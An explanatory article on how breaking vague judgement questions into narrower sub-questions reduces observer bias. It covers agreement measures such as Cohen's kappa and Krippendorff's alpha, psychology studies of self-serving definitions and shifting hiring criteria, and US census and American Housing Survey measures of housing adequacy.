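# Breaking Vague Judgement Questions into Answerable Parts to Reduce Observer Bias

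## Vague judgement questions and how agreement between raters is measured

A vague judgement question, such as "Is homemaking a profession?", asks for a judgement about a property without specifying what counts as having it. Two careful people who know the same homemaker's working week in detail could answer this question differently without either having a fact wrong. One might say no because she takes a profession to be work that brings in an income, while the other says yes because he takes it to be work that requires a good deal of effort. Verheyen, Droeshout and Storms (2019), in *Age-Related Degree and Criteria Differences in Semantic Categorization*, use this example to show how people can apply an ordinary word differently without anyone misusing it.

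Many kinds of rating depend on vague judgement questions. Housing officers decide whether a home is adequate, clinicians whether a patient is depressed, examiners whether an essay is good, and AI developers whether a model's answer is helpful. The answer is recorded in a data set as a description of the home or the essay, although it partly reflects the rater. One remedy is to replace the vague question with several narrower ones, so that raters have less room to apply their own definition of the word.

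### Terms

A rater, or observer, is the person or model that gives the judgement. A sub-question is a narrower question about one part of the property, which a rater can answer from what is in front of them. For the question about professions, sub-questions include "Does this work bring in an income?" and "Does it take at least thirty hours a week?" Decomposition replaces one vague judgement question with several sub-questions and a combination rule, which is a stated way to turn the answers into one verdict. Here the rule might be that an activity counts as a profession only if both answers are yes.

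Raters need a rule for combining the criteria as well as the criteria themselves. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* discusses the philosopher William Alston's example of the word "religion", which has several criteria. An activity that meets all of them is a religion and an activity that meets none is not, but the word neither applies nor fails to apply to one that meets a middling number. Without a rule, raters will each settle those middle cases in their own way.

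Spitzer recalls in *The Development of Diagnostic Criteria in Psychiatry* that DSM-II, the diagnostic manual American psychiatrists used around 1970, described each disorder in general and often vague terms. A group at Washington University in St. Louis then wrote criteria for 15 disorders, listing the symptoms a patient had to show and, in many cases, the symptoms that ruled the diagnosis out. A clinician using such criteria answers a series of questions about symptoms, and a rule turns the answers into a diagnosis.

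A holistic rating is one overall score or verdict given directly. An analytic rating consists of separate scores on several parts, usually combined afterwards. A rubric is a written set of criteria for rating, with or without descriptions of each score level, and an anchor is a description or example that fixes what one point on the scale means. An LLM judge is a large language model that rates outputs, usually those of other models. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) includes a prompt for such a judge, with an instruction, the response to rate, a reference answer worth 5 points and a rubric that describes every score from 1 to 5. The judge writes feedback and then gives a single whole number, so a rating can use a full rubric with anchors and still end in one overall score.

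Not every analytic rating is a decomposition in the sense used here. An examiner who gives separate marks for "clarity" and "depth" instead of a single mark is still answering vague judgement questions.

### Three sources of disagreement

Two raters who disagree may have seen different facts, may set different thresholds, or may mean different things by the word.

Raters most often disagree because they have different facts. Petersen's textbook chapter *The Interview and the DSM* uses the term "information variance" for this problem in unscripted interviews, where each clinician follows a different line of conversation and comes away with different information. If one of the two raters above had heard only about the homemaker's school run, and the other had also heard about the nursing of an elderly parent, that difference alone could have made them disagree about effort. Giving both raters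 the same file would have prevented this.

Two raters who share the same file can still apply different thresholds. They may agree that a profession is work that takes effort, and agree on how much effort video game testing takes, but one may require more effort than the other before calling it a profession. Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, give the example of one person who calls a woman tall from 175 cm and another who does so only from 180 cm. The 2019 paper calls this "vagueness in degree".

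Raters who mean different things by the same word are using different criteria, income for one and effort for the other. The 2019 paper calls this "vagueness in criteria" (the 2013 paper called it ambiguity). It can change how raters rank things as well as where they draw the line. In Verheyen and Storms' example, a person who thinks of sport as strenuous will rank hiking above darts, while a person who thinks of rules and competition will do the reverse.

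A formula from Verheyen and colleagues makes the distinction exact. Give each item a position β on a scale of how well it meets the criterion, and give each rater a threshold θ on the same scale. The probability that the rater says yes is then

Pr(yes) = e^(β − θ) / (1 + e^(β − θ)).

A rater says yes half the time to an item exactly at their threshold. If homemaking has position 1, a rater with threshold 0 says yes with probability 0.73, and a rater with threshold 2 says yes with probability 0.27. These two raters differ only in their threshold, θ. When raters mean different things, the item's position, β, differs between them. For example, homemaking ranks high on a scale of effort but low on a scale of income.

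Some disagreements fall between the categories. Two raters may both use effort as the criterion and require the same amount of it, but one thinks testing video games is exhausting and the other thinks it is easy. Verheyen and colleagues group this with differences in criteria, because the item's position differs between the raters. For someone designing a rating, it is often closer to a difference in facts, since a description of the tester's working day might settle the disagreement.

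Breaking a vague question into parts mainly reduces differences in how raters interpret it. Once the form has separate questions about income and hours, raters no longer have to choose between the two notions of a profession. The designer makes that choice for them, which helps only if the designer chooses well.

Breaking a vague question into parts helps with differences in raters' thresholds only where the sub-question states the cut-off. Raters asked "Does it take a lot of effort?" still apply their own thresholds, while "Does it take at least thirty hours a week?" gives them all the same one. Verheyen and Storms make the same point about baldness, noting that people who agree to judge it by the number of hairs can still disagree about how many hairs a man can have and still count as bald.

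Rewording a question cannot supply a fact missing from the file, such as an income. But a fixed list of questions does get every rater to look for the same things. Petersen credits structured interviews, in which the questions and scoring are set in advance, with reducing differences in both the information raters have and the criteria they use.

### Bias, random error, reliability and validity

Observer bias is a consistent difference in ratings caused by the rater rather than the thing rated. The rater who requires an income will say no to homemakers, volunteers and unpaid carers every time. Random error has no consistent direction. It occurs when, for example, a rater misreads a line, or hesitates over a borderline case and would have answered differently the next day. Averaging over many ratings shrinks random error, but it doesn't remove the income rater's bias, because that rater's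 errors all lean the same way. *Systematic and Random Disagreement and the Reliability of Nominal Data* (2008) proposes separate measures for the two kinds of disagreement, partly to help people who write rating instructions.

When raters differ only in their thresholds, statistics can remove much of the bias afterwards. Niu, Bradley and colleagues, in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, describe a model that estimates each rater's severity along with the proficiency of the person rated and the difficulty of the task, so that an analyst can adjust for a harsh rater. In its basic form, the model gives each rater one severity figure, which cannot correct for a rater who understands the vague word differently and is therefore harsh on some items and lenient on others.

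Reliability is how far repeated ratings of the same thing, by the same or different raters, agree. Validity is how far a rating reflects the property it is meant to measure. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, recommend testing reliability by giving different raters the same instructions and items and checking whether they produce the same data. The raters must work independently, the items should be close to a random sample of those in question, and the raters should be of a kind that can be found elsewhere. Even then, a test can overstate reliability. Petersen points out that if one clinician conducts an interview and a second only watches, their agreement does not capture differences in interviewing style. Both clinicians hear the same answers, so the test misses any disagreement that would arise if each conducted a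 separate interview.

High reliability does not guarantee validity, because comparing raters can reveal only the biases on which they differ. Artstein and Poesio note in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that two observers "may well share the same prejudice while still being objectively wrong". Suppose two raters judge 200 AI answers for helpfulness and both unknowingly mistake length for helpfulness. They agree on all 200 and would agree again a month later, so their ratings are perfectly reliable. But the ratings measure length, and both raters mark a short answer "unhelpful" even when it solves the user's problem.

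Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as a precondition for showing validity, because if raters are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the scheme does not suit the material.

### Cohen's kappa, worked by hand

Suppose two raters each answer the same yes-or-no question about 100 items, with these results.

| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: yes** | 40 | 15 | 55 |
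| **Rater A: no** | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| **Total** | 55 | 45 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 30 = 70 items, so raw agreement is 0.70. But they would have agreed on a good many items even if they had answered without looking. Cohen's kappa, a measure from 1960, estimates how many from each rater's own rate of yes and no. Both raters say yes 55 per cent of the time, so by chance alone both would say yes on 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025 of the items and both would say no on 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.505. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance that the raters achieved, divided by the agreement beyond chance that was available:

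κ = (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.195 / 0.495 ≈ 0.39.

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Our two raters got about two fifths of the way.

Correcting for chance agreement matters a great deal when a study tests a change of question. Artstein and Poesio explain that raw agreement depends on the number of categories, since raters who pick at random agree half the time with two answers and a third of the time with three. With five answers, they would agree a fifth of the time. So a designer who replaces a five-point scale with yes-or-no sub-questions can expect raw agreement to rise even if nobody understands the questions any better.

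Raw agreement also depends on how common each answer is. If two raters each answer yes for 95 per cent of items, the agreement expected by chance is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so raters who agree on 90 per cent of items have done slightly worse than chance. High raw agreement on a checklist question that nearly every case passes can therefore be due to chance.

The threshold for an acceptable kappa is set by convention. Artstein and Poesio mention 0.67 as an accepted threshold, and Petersen counts values above 0.75 as good. Our kappa of 0.39 is below both. Hayes and Krippendorff argue that the test should be whether the remaining disagreement is tolerable for the data's intended use, not whether agreement is better than chance.

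Kappa can rise when a consistent bias enters the ratings. If the 70 agreements in the table stay the same, but A says yes and B says no in all 30 disagreements, then A says yes to 70 items and B to 40, so A is more lenient. Raw agreement is still 0.70, but chance agreement falls to 0.70 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.46, and kappa rises to 0.24 / 0.54 ≈ 0.44. Hayes and Krippendorff object to kappa because it calculates chance agreement from how often each rater gives each answer, so systematic disagreement can inflate it.

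### What Krippendorff's alpha adds

Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. As before, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level. The expected disagreement is calculated from all the raters' answers pooled together. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives a formula for yes-or-no data. With that formula, alpha is about 0.40 for the table above and exactly the same for the lopsided version, so the one rater's leniency does not raise it.

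Kappa in its original form also requires exactly two raters and unordered categories. Alpha works with any number of raters because it compares the answers to each item in pairs. It can be used when some answers are missing, since an item that three of five raters answered still yields pairs, and only an item with a single answer is excluded. It can also account for the order of a scale, so that a 4 against a 5 counts as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

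That last feature can change the result a lot. Hayes and Krippendorff give an example in which five observers rate 40 newspaper articles on how they portray a political challenger's chances, using four levels from sure loser to likely winner. Some observers skipped some articles, leaving 159 of a possible 200 judgements. Alpha is 0.76 if the calculation treats the four levels as ordered and 0.48 if it treats them as unordered categories, because most disagreements are only one level apart. Comparing two alphas therefore requires knowing which version each one is.

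The number of items also affects how precisely alpha can be estimated. Hayes and Krippendorff recomputed alpha on 10,000 random resamples of the paired judgements and obtained a 95 per cent interval from 0.71 to 0.81. With 40 items, a difference of a few hundredths between two wordings of a question could easily come from which items happened to be sampled.

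## Why raters supply their own meaning, and how to tell

A low kappa alone doesn't show whether the raters saw different facts, set different thresholds or meant different things by the same word. Decomposition mainly helps with differences in meaning, so a designer needs to know how they arise and how to recognise them in a set of ratings. Much of the evidence comes from psychological studies of how people rate themselves, when they are strongly tempted to pick a convenient meaning.

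### Vague traits and flattering self-ratings

In 1976–77 the College Board, an American testing organisation, asked a million high-school students how they compared with their peers. Seventy per cent rated themselves above average in leadership, and 2 per cent below. Sixty per cent rated themselves above average in athletic ability, and 6 per cent below. None rated themselves below average in getting along with others, and a quarter placed themselves in the top 1 per cent.

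Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg (2012), in *Ambiguity and Self-Evaluation*, a reprint of a 1989 paper, cite these figures and attribute such ratings partly to the wording of the question. A student who wonders whether she is a good leader can think of organising, inspiring or listening, and will probably think of whichever she does well. If she is asked whether she is punctual, she can only think about how often she is late. *A New Look at Motivated Inference* (Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman, 1995) reports that people in these experiments rated themselves too highly on traits they could define freely, but showed no discernible bias on traits like punctuality.

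In one of the 1989 experiments, some participants listed their own criteria for a trait before rating themselves on it, and their ratings stayed just as flattering. Others had to rate themselves by a list that another participant had written, and their ratings fell. The trait was the same in both cases, so the difference came from whose criteria people used. Telling raters to think carefully about what they mean by "helpful" is therefore unlikely to do much, and a rating form needs to give them a shared definition.

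A flattering self-rating can be accurate. Dunning and colleagues point out that if people define leadership differently, most of them can be above average, each by their own definition. But adding up their answers then mixes ratings of different qualities. The College Board's 70 per cent, for example, may combine answers about organising, inspiring and listening in unknown proportions.

*The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2019) pooled the research and found a robust tendency for people to rate themselves as better than average, which was stronger for personality traits than for abilities. Vague wording could explain this difference, since "kind" leaves more room for interpretation than "good at arithmetic". But this is weaker evidence than the experiment with the borrowed lists, because traits and abilities differ in other ways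 too. For instance, people get test results for arithmetic but rarely for kindness.

### Where the definitions come from

People often base a definition on their own traits. According to Dunning and colleagues, those who call themselves ambitious and persistent think these qualities matter more in a leader than other people do, while those who call themselves friendly put more weight on friendliness.

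The same thing happens with words that are less plainly flattering. Five studies in *Idiosyncratic trait definitions* (McElwee and Dunning, 1995) found that people who rated themselves differently on a trait also associated different behaviour with it. Participants who described themselves as dominant defined dominance mostly by its desirable side, while the others stressed its undesirable side. Self-ratings also shifted when the researchers drew attention to good or bad examples of dominant behaviour. A rater's definition is therefore not entirely fixed, and a memorable example in the instructions or an extreme case early in the batch could change it.

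Wanting to look good can lead people to form such a definition on the spot. In one of the 1995 experiments, 32 Cornell undergraduates came for a role play about therapy. Half learned that they would play the therapist, and half that they would only watch. While they waited, they all read about a successful therapist called Beth. She was the youngest in her family, was tall, had high grades, was good at the verbal part of a university entrance test, was active in student societies, and held leading positions in them. The students rated how much each of these six attributes had contributed to her success, on a scale from 1 to 9, and then reported which of them they shared.

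Only the students about to play the therapist rated the attributes they shared with Beth as more important than the ones they lacked. The researchers first standardised the ratings of each attribute. Otherwise, if everyone thought student societies mattered more than height, and most students belonged to a society, this common opinion would have looked self-serving. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant (p < 0.04), but with 16 students in each, the estimate of its size is rough. In a second experiment, students who had just failed an intellectual test gave self-serving accounts of what makes a marriage succeed, and students who had done well did not.

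Raters' definitions can come from experience as well as vanity. Dunning and colleagues give the example of drivers from Boston and drivers from the countryside, who face different road conditions and so learn different ideas of good driving. Two driving examiners with those backgrounds could disagree for years about which learners are "safe", even if neither had anything to gain.

Both kinds of definition carry over into judgements of other people. In the third of the 1995 experiments, students who had failed the test rated people similar to themselves more favourably than people unlike them, while students who had succeeded did not. Hayes and Dunning, in *Construal Processes and Trait Ambiguity* (1997), compared people's ratings of themselves with their peers' ratings of them, and found less agreement on traits that cover many kinds of behaviour. "Sophisticated", for example, can refer to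 taste in music, manners or knowledge of politics, so two people who know each other well can still be rating different things.

### Fixing the meaning can move the answer

When a designer supplies a definition, raters no longer choose their own, but their average answer then depends on which definition the designer picked. *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty*, a preregistered study of 756 online workers in the United States, shows how much the choice of definition can affect the answers. Participants compared their abilities with other people's. One group saw the abilities in their original, neutral wording, a second saw an easy interpretation of each, and a third saw a difficult one. For driving, an easy interpretation might be keeping to the speed limit on an empty road, and a difficult one might be recovering from a skid on ice.

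Participants found both narrower versions less ambiguous than the original. Yet compared with the neutral group, those with the easy version rated themselves above average and those with the difficult version rated themselves below it, so clearer wording did not make the self-ratings accurate. Vague wording also cannot fully explain flattering self-ratings, because people seem to give too little thought to how easy or hard a task is for everyone else. Similarly, when raters judge other people's work, a precise sub-question could set a standard that nearly everything meets or nearly everything fails.

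### Criteria that change with the case

A rater can also change definitions from one case to the next. Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen's *Constructed Criteria* (2005) reports three experiments on this in hiring.

In the first experiment, participants assessed an applicant for police chief who was either a man or a woman, and either streetwise or well educated. They saw the man and the woman as equally qualified when their records were the same, but they considered a qualification more important for the job when the male applicant had it. The second experiment used a stereotypically female job, a professorship in women's studies, and participants shifted their criteria in favour of the woman. In the third, the participants who committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender showed no discrimination.

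If raters do behave this way, scoring each qualification separately is not enough to prevent the bias. In these experiments the scores were fair, but the weights raters gave them were biased. A rater who scores education and street experience separately and then makes an "overall" judgement can still choose how much each one counts. The form's designer would have to fix the rule for combining the scores before anyone sees a case.

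The original finding has not held up well, however. Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, including Uhlmann, note in *Creative destruction in science* (2020) that the early experiments used small samples. They ran a much larger study with materials from the first experiment and a related one from 2007. This time male raters slightly favoured the female applicant, by 0.128 standard deviations, and female raters showed almost no preference (0.018 in favour of the man). Of 194 researchers who forecast the outcome, 184 expected male raters to discriminate against the woman.

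The shift in criteria did not reappear in its original form either. Overall, the applicant's gender affected neither how raters saw the applicants nor which qualifications they considered important. Raters who thought themselves especially objective did adjust the criteria, but in favour of the woman. Tierney and colleagues found that participants who had taken part in similar studies before, or who strongly rejected sexist beliefs, tended to favour women. Some may therefore have guessed the purpose of the study and tried not to look sexist. Social attitudes may also have changed in the fifteen or so years between the studies. The 2005 experiments are poor evidence about which group raters favour today, and only moderate evidence that raters adjust their criteria to favour either group.

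The replication built on the first experiment, not the third, so it provides little evidence on whether committing to criteria works. Better evidence comes from a large preregistered experiment by Charles Ebersole (2019), which Tierney and colleagues reanalysed. Participants judged scientific studies that compared the effects of home care and day care on children, one using random assignment and the other statistical matching. Participants who went straight to the results rejected the method and findings of a study that contradicted what they already believed, but those who had first stated which method they considered more valid did not.

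Some of Ebersole's participants believed that home care was better for children but used day care or expected to, so they had reason to hope the research would favour day care. They still judged the studies by their beliefs, not their hopes. A rater with no stake in the result may therefore bend the criteria towards what they expect to find.

This seems to conflict with the 1989 experiment, in which people who listed their own criteria still rated themselves as highly as before. That is probably because they already knew they were rating themselves when they wrote the list, so they could choose criteria that suited them. Ebersole's participants, however, chose a method before they knew which conclusion it would support. This suggests settling the criteria on a rating form before raters open the first file.

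### Diagnosing a vague question

Before rewriting a question, a designer can check whether the problem is that raters interpret it differently. The check requires at least two raters, a batch of ordinary items and one repeat session.

1. The raters independently answer the question for the same items, from the same files. A hundred items is a reasonable number for a yes-or-no question. The batch should be a random sample, because a hand-picked set of hard cases makes any question look vague.
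2. A few weeks later, each rater answers again for a random subset of the items, in a new order and without seeing the earlier answers. If the gap is too short, raters remember what they wrote and seem more consistent than they are.
3. After the last rating, each rater writes down what they took the word to mean and what would have changed a typical "no" into a "yes". They do this separately. The definitions come last because writing them earlier could change the ratings under test.
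4. The designer calculates how well each rater agrees with themselves and how well the raters agree with each other, using the same measure for both.
5. The designer then looks at the direction of the disagreements between raters. With a yes-or-no question, that means counting the items to which only the first rater said yes, and the items to which only the second did. With a graded scale, it means checking whether the raters put the items in the same order and whether one rater's scores are lower throughout.

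The fourth step works because a rater who answers twice uses roughly the same definition and threshold both times, so any disagreement between the two sessions gives an estimate of random error. If two different raters disagree much more than that, random error alone doesn't explain the difference, and the fifth step helps to find the cause.

Suppose the raters share a meaning and differ only in threshold. Then the stricter rater's yeses are nearly all yeses for the lenient one too, and the disagreements run in one direction. If the raters mean different things, each will say yes to some items that the other rejects. These are the main patterns:

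| Each rater with themselves | Raters with each other | Direction of disagreements | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Nearly all one way | Different thresholds |
| High | Low | Both ways | Different meanings |
| Low | Low | Both ways | Carelessness, thin files, or a meaning that changes from day to day |
| High | High | Few disagreements | A shared meaning, which may still be the wrong one |

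The question may still be at fault in the third row. The experiments on dominance suggest that a person may have no settled definition and use whichever comes to mind. The written definitions help identify such cases, since a rater who cannot say what would change their answer probably has no settled definition.

### An invented example

In this invented example, two raters, Anna and Ben, read descriptions of 100 families and answer the question "Is this family of high status?" Each says yes to 50 families, as follows.

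| | Ben: yes | Ben: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anna: yes** | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| **Anna: no** | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 70 families and would agree on 50 by chance, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. A month later, each of them rates 40 of the families again and gives the same answer as before for 37, or 92.5 per cent. Yes and no are about equally common, so chance agreement is again 0.50, and kappa within each rater is (0.925 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.85.

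If Anna and Ben had shared a meaning and a threshold, they should have agreed with each other about as well as each agrees with themselves. They would then have disagreed on 7 or 8 of the 100 families, but they disagreed on 30. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance in which families were chosen, because the 95 per cent intervals do not overlap. The interval is roughly 0.22 to 0.58 for their agreement with each other (0.40), and roughly 0.7 to 1 for each rater's agreement with themselves (0.85).

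The disagreements are evenly split, with 15 families that only Anna considers high status and 15 that only Ben does. If they had differed only in threshold, with Anna more lenient, she alone might have said yes to 27 families and Ben alone to 3, but kappa would have been almost the same, at 0.43.

The written definitions suggest that Anna judges a family's status by its money, and Ben by how educated and respected its members are. People are not always right about how they reach their judgements, so the designer should test this explanation against the ratings. A colleague who has not seen the answers sorts the families by income and education. Income and education indicate the same status for 74 families and conflict for 26, such as those of a wealthy scrap dealer who left school at fourteen or a schoolteacher with four children and an overdraft.

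Anna and Ben disagree on 6 of the 74 families where their definitions agree, and on 24 of the 26 where their definitions conflict. Random error would produce about 6 disagreements among the 74. The much higher rate among the 26 is strong evidence that the differing definitions are the cause. As a last check, the designer can ask both raters to state the income and education of a few of the disputed families. If they give the same answers, they have read the files alike and differ only over what status means.

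The designer can resolve Anna and Ben's disagreement by asking about income and education separately and stating how the answers combine, unless the survey is meant to find out what people like them mean by status. If their thresholds had differed instead, stating a cut-off might have been enough. If each rater's agreement with their own earlier answers had also been only 0.40, the designer would have had to look first at the files and at how the raters were working.

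### What the check can miss

With more than two raters, average agreement can hide how the raters are split. Suppose two of four raters judge status by money and the other two judge it by education. Agreement is 0.80 between raters in the same camp and 0.20 between raters in different camps. There are two pairs within camps and four across them, so the average is (2 × 0.80 + 4 × 0.20) / 6 = 0.40. The designer should therefore look at every pair. High agreement within two camps and low agreement between them suggests two competing definitions, but if every pair agrees at about 0.40, each rater may have a different definition.

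Repeat ratings also cannot detect criteria that change with the case. A rater who values education in male applicants and experience in female ones will give each applicant the same verdict in both sessions, and so will look consistent. To find this kind of bias, the designer has to use Uhlmann and Cohen's method of varying a detail that should not matter. Half of the raters, chosen at random, see a file with a man's name, and the other half see the same file with a woman's name. Each rater also states how important each qualification was. If the verdicts differ but the scores for each qualification stay the same, the importance ratings will show whether the criteria changed.

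## A worked example: deciding whether a home is adequate

The US government has counted bad housing since 1940. In the first three censuses to do so, census workers judged the condition of each home. Since the 1970s, interviewers for a separate survey have asked residents about particular defects, and the survey has applied a fixed rule to their answers to rate each home. Researchers have tested both methods, so we can see in some detail what changes when a list of defects replaces a judgement.

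### Three censuses, three questions

In the 1940 census, enumerators reported whether a building needed major repairs. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Measuring America*, a building did if part of it, such as the roof or foundation, needed repair or replacement, and continued neglect would make the building unsound and unsafe to live in. Burroughs (1952) reports in *Surveying Structural Level and Condition of Farmhouses* that enumerators sometimes took the occupant's word for this and sometimes used their own judgement, and had no uniform standard for either. The question also missed some of the worst housing, because a shack in good repair went into the same category as a solid house.

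The 1950 census replaced this with "dilapidated" or "not dilapidated", and the enumerator had to decide by looking, without asking the householder. A home counted as dilapidated if it had one critical defect, enough minor defects to make it unsafe or poor shelter, or inadequate original construction, such as makeshift walls or a dirt floor. Enumerators had an illustrated section in their manual and perhaps half an hour of training, including a film. The instructions also warned them that a home was not dilapidated just because it was old or dingy, and that fresh paint did not rule dilapidation out.

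These were much better instructions, but the enumerator still had to decide how many minor defects were "enough". The form had room only for the verdict because, Burroughs explains, including all the descriptive detail behind each judgement would have made it far too long. So nobody could tell from a completed form which defects the enumerator had seen.

In 1960 the Census Bureau split "not dilapidated" into "sound" and "deteriorating". Sources disagree about how much guidance enumerators had for choosing between them. The U.S. Census Bureau describes a list of slight, intermediate and critical defects, while *Condition of housing*, a page from IPUMS, a project that distributes census data, states that the instructions had no specific guidelines. The Bureau's account is more likely to be right, because it is specific and the Bureau ran the census. The IPUMS claim may rest on the instructions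 to householders. IPUMS's *1960 Census* reproduces those instructions and notes that the enumerator recorded the home's condition on a separate form, so householders needed no guidance on it.

### Why the 1970 census dropped the rating

In *Measuring quality of housing, appraisal of census statistics and methods* (Pritzker and Selove, 1967), the Census Bureau later examined how well this had worked. Casey, in *The Effect of Race on Opinions of Structure and Neighborhood Quality*, quotes the Bureau's conclusion that "the statistics are unreliable". The Bureau's best estimate was that if a second group of enumerators had rated the country's homes, the two groups would have agreed on only about a third of the homes that either group called deteriorating or dilapidated.

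That figure leaves out the homes that both groups would have called sound, so it is lower than raw agreement. Suppose each group flags 160 of 1,000 homes as less than sound, and 80 of these are the same homes. Together the groups flag 240 homes, and both flag a third of them. Yet they agree on 840 of the 1,000, the 80 they both flag and the 760 they both consider sound. Kappa is about 0.40, much the same as for Anna and Ben's ratings of family status. For anyone planning repairs or clearance, the relevant figure is the share of flagged homes that both groups flagged, since a home flagged by one group had only an even chance of being flagged by the other.

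The U.S. Census Bureau's *1970 Census Instructions to Enumerators* confirms that the 1970 census dropped the question on condition, and Casey attributes this to the evidence of unreliability. The census instead counted homes that lacked some or all plumbing. Missing plumbing was easier to establish than dilapidation, but counting it could not identify homes with other defects, such as a collapsing roof. The Bureau indirectly estimated the number of dilapidated homes with full plumbing from a smaller survey taken after the census.

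If the Bureau's account of 1960 is right, enumerators had a list of defects and their ratings were still unreliable. When raters keep the criteria in their heads and record only one verdict, they can each apply the criteria differently, and the form won't show it. The appraisal doesn't show how much worse the enumerators would have done without the list.

### Recording the defects instead

Burroughs, who worked on a 1950 survey of farmhouses for the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, describes a different approach. Enumerators ticked phrases on a form to describe each part of the house. For wooden walls, they chose from four descriptions: siding that was missing, rotten, loose or badly warped over more than a quarter of any side; the same damage over less than a quarter; deterioration that needed only maintenance; or no noticeable defects. Office staff, rather than the enumerators, later rated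 each house high, intermediate or low using a fixed rule, under which the worst part of the house generally determined the rating.

Quality checkers then went back to 88 of the houses and filled in the same form. On average, checker and enumerator agreed on 70 per cent of the items, but agreement varied a great deal:

| Item | Houses with the same answer (of 88) |
|---|---|
| Size | 86 |
| Type of construction | 82 |
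| Weather-tightness | 79 |
| Material of outside walls | 78 |
| Condition of outside walls | 46 |
| Condition of foundation, ignoring settling | 45 |
| Condition of roof covering | 42 |

Some of the gap arises because the condition items offered more answers to choose from, which makes chance agreement less likely. But the checker and enumerator were two or more grades apart on the roof covering for 16 of the 88 houses, which is hard to explain as borderline cases, so the office left roof covering out of the final rating. It could do so only because the form recorded each answer separately, since a single verdict per house would not have shown that roofs were the problem.

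Many of the disagreements also cancelled out. The checker and the enumerator disagreed about the foundation type of 48 houses, but the totals for each type were off by only 13. The survey therefore described farmhouses in general more accurately than it classified any particular one.

Another federal survey had already divided the house into parts in 1934, when it had local people rate each part of a farmhouse as "good", "fair" or "poor". According to the survey's own report, which Burroughs quotes, the results probably reflected the standards of each county. Each part still called for a vague judgement. At the other extreme, the American Public Health Association published an appraisal method in the mid-1940s that Burroughs calls the most detailed he knew. It required intensive training, close supervision and long reports, so it was practical for a city slum but too expensive for a national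 survey.

Photographs can also give raters a common standard. *The Pictorial Housing Survey* (Zumpano and Mansfield, 1979) reports a preliminary field test in Dallas in which field workers rated homes using either a portfolio of photographs of various housing conditions or verbal descriptions. The photographs produced more consistent ratings. This suggests that the pictures in the 1950 manual were a sensible idea, although a preliminary test in one city can't show how much they helped.

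### The American Housing Survey's rule

The American Housing Survey, which began in 1973, collects answers from residents. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) funds it and the Census Bureau conducts it. HUD wanted to know how much of the country's housing met the Housing Act of 1949's goal of "a decent home and a suitable living environment", so it developed a measure that sorts occupied homes into adequate, moderately inadequate and severely inadequate.

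*Psychometrics of Housing Quality Measurement in the American Housing Survey* (Newman and Garboden, 2013) gives the rule as it applied to the 2007 survey. A home is severely inadequate if it meets any one condition in the middle column below. If it meets none of those but at least one in the right-hand column, it is moderately inadequate. Every other home is adequate.

| | Severely inadequate | Moderately inadequate |
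|---|---|---|
| **Plumbing** | Fewer than two full bathrooms, and at least one of these: no hot and cold running water, no bathtub or shower, no flush toilet, or plumbing shared with another household | More than two toilet breakdowns of over 6 hours |
| **Heating** | Cold for 24 hours or more, and more than two heating breakdowns of over 6 hours | Main heating is unvented room heaters burning kerosene, gas or oil |
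| **Electricity** | No electricity in use | |
| **Wiring** | Exposed wiring, and not every room has a working socket, and fuses have blown more than twice | |
| **Disrepair** | Five or six of the six signs listed below | Three or four of the six signs |
| **Kitchen** | | Incomplete kitchen facilities |

The six signs of disrepair are:

- a leak from outside in the last 12 months
- a leak from inside in the last 12 months
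- holes in the floor
- open cracks wider than a dime
- an area of peeling paint larger than 8 by 11 inches
- rats seen recently in the home

Published versions of the rule differ slightly. *Housing Adequacy and Quality As Measured by the AHS* (Eggers and Moumen, 2013) leaves out the condition about having fewer than two bathrooms, and *Housing Value, Costs, and Measures of Physical Adequacy* (Emrath and Taylor, 2012) sets the heating cut-off at two breakdowns instead of three. Anyone reproducing the classification should therefore work from the survey's codebook for the relevant year.

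In 2007, 95.0 per cent of homes were adequate, 3.5 per cent moderately inadequate and 1.6 per cent severely inadequate. Renters were about three times as likely as owners to live in a severely inadequate home (3.1 per cent compared with 0.9 per cent).

The data did not determine this list. Casey quotes a memo to the federal council planning the 1980 census. The memo reported that analysts had found no subset of the survey's questions that gave a clear basis for defining housing quality. Emrath and Taylor consulted an economist who had helped develop the survey in the 1970s. He recalled that considerable thought went into the categories, but that nobody had compared alternative definitions in an economic model.

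### An invented home

Maria, an invented tenant, rents a small house with a complete kitchen and one complete bathroom, which only her household uses. Last winter the heating failed twice, for a day each time, and the house was cold for more than 24 hours. The hall has exposed wiring and the fuses have blown three times, but every room has a working socket. Rain came through the roof in March and a pipe leaked in June. The bedroom wall has an open crack wider than a dime and, next to it, a patch of peeling paint the size of a postcard. Maria has seen mice, but no rats.

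One visitor might call this home adequate because it has heating, water and a kitchen, while another might call it inadequate because of the wiring. Under the rule, the plumbing passes, and so does the heating, because it didn't fail more than twice. The wiring meets only two of the three conditions required to count as a problem. The patch of paint is too small to count as a sign of disrepair, and mice don't count, but the roof leak, the pipe leak and the crack do. With these three signs of disrepair, Maria's home is moderately inadequate.

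Small changes would move the home to another category. A third heating failure would make it severely inadequate. If the landlord filled the crack, it would become adequate, even with the same wiring and unreliable heating, because near misses under different headings are not added together. If a neighbour regularly used Maria's shower, the home would be severely inadequate even if it had no defects.

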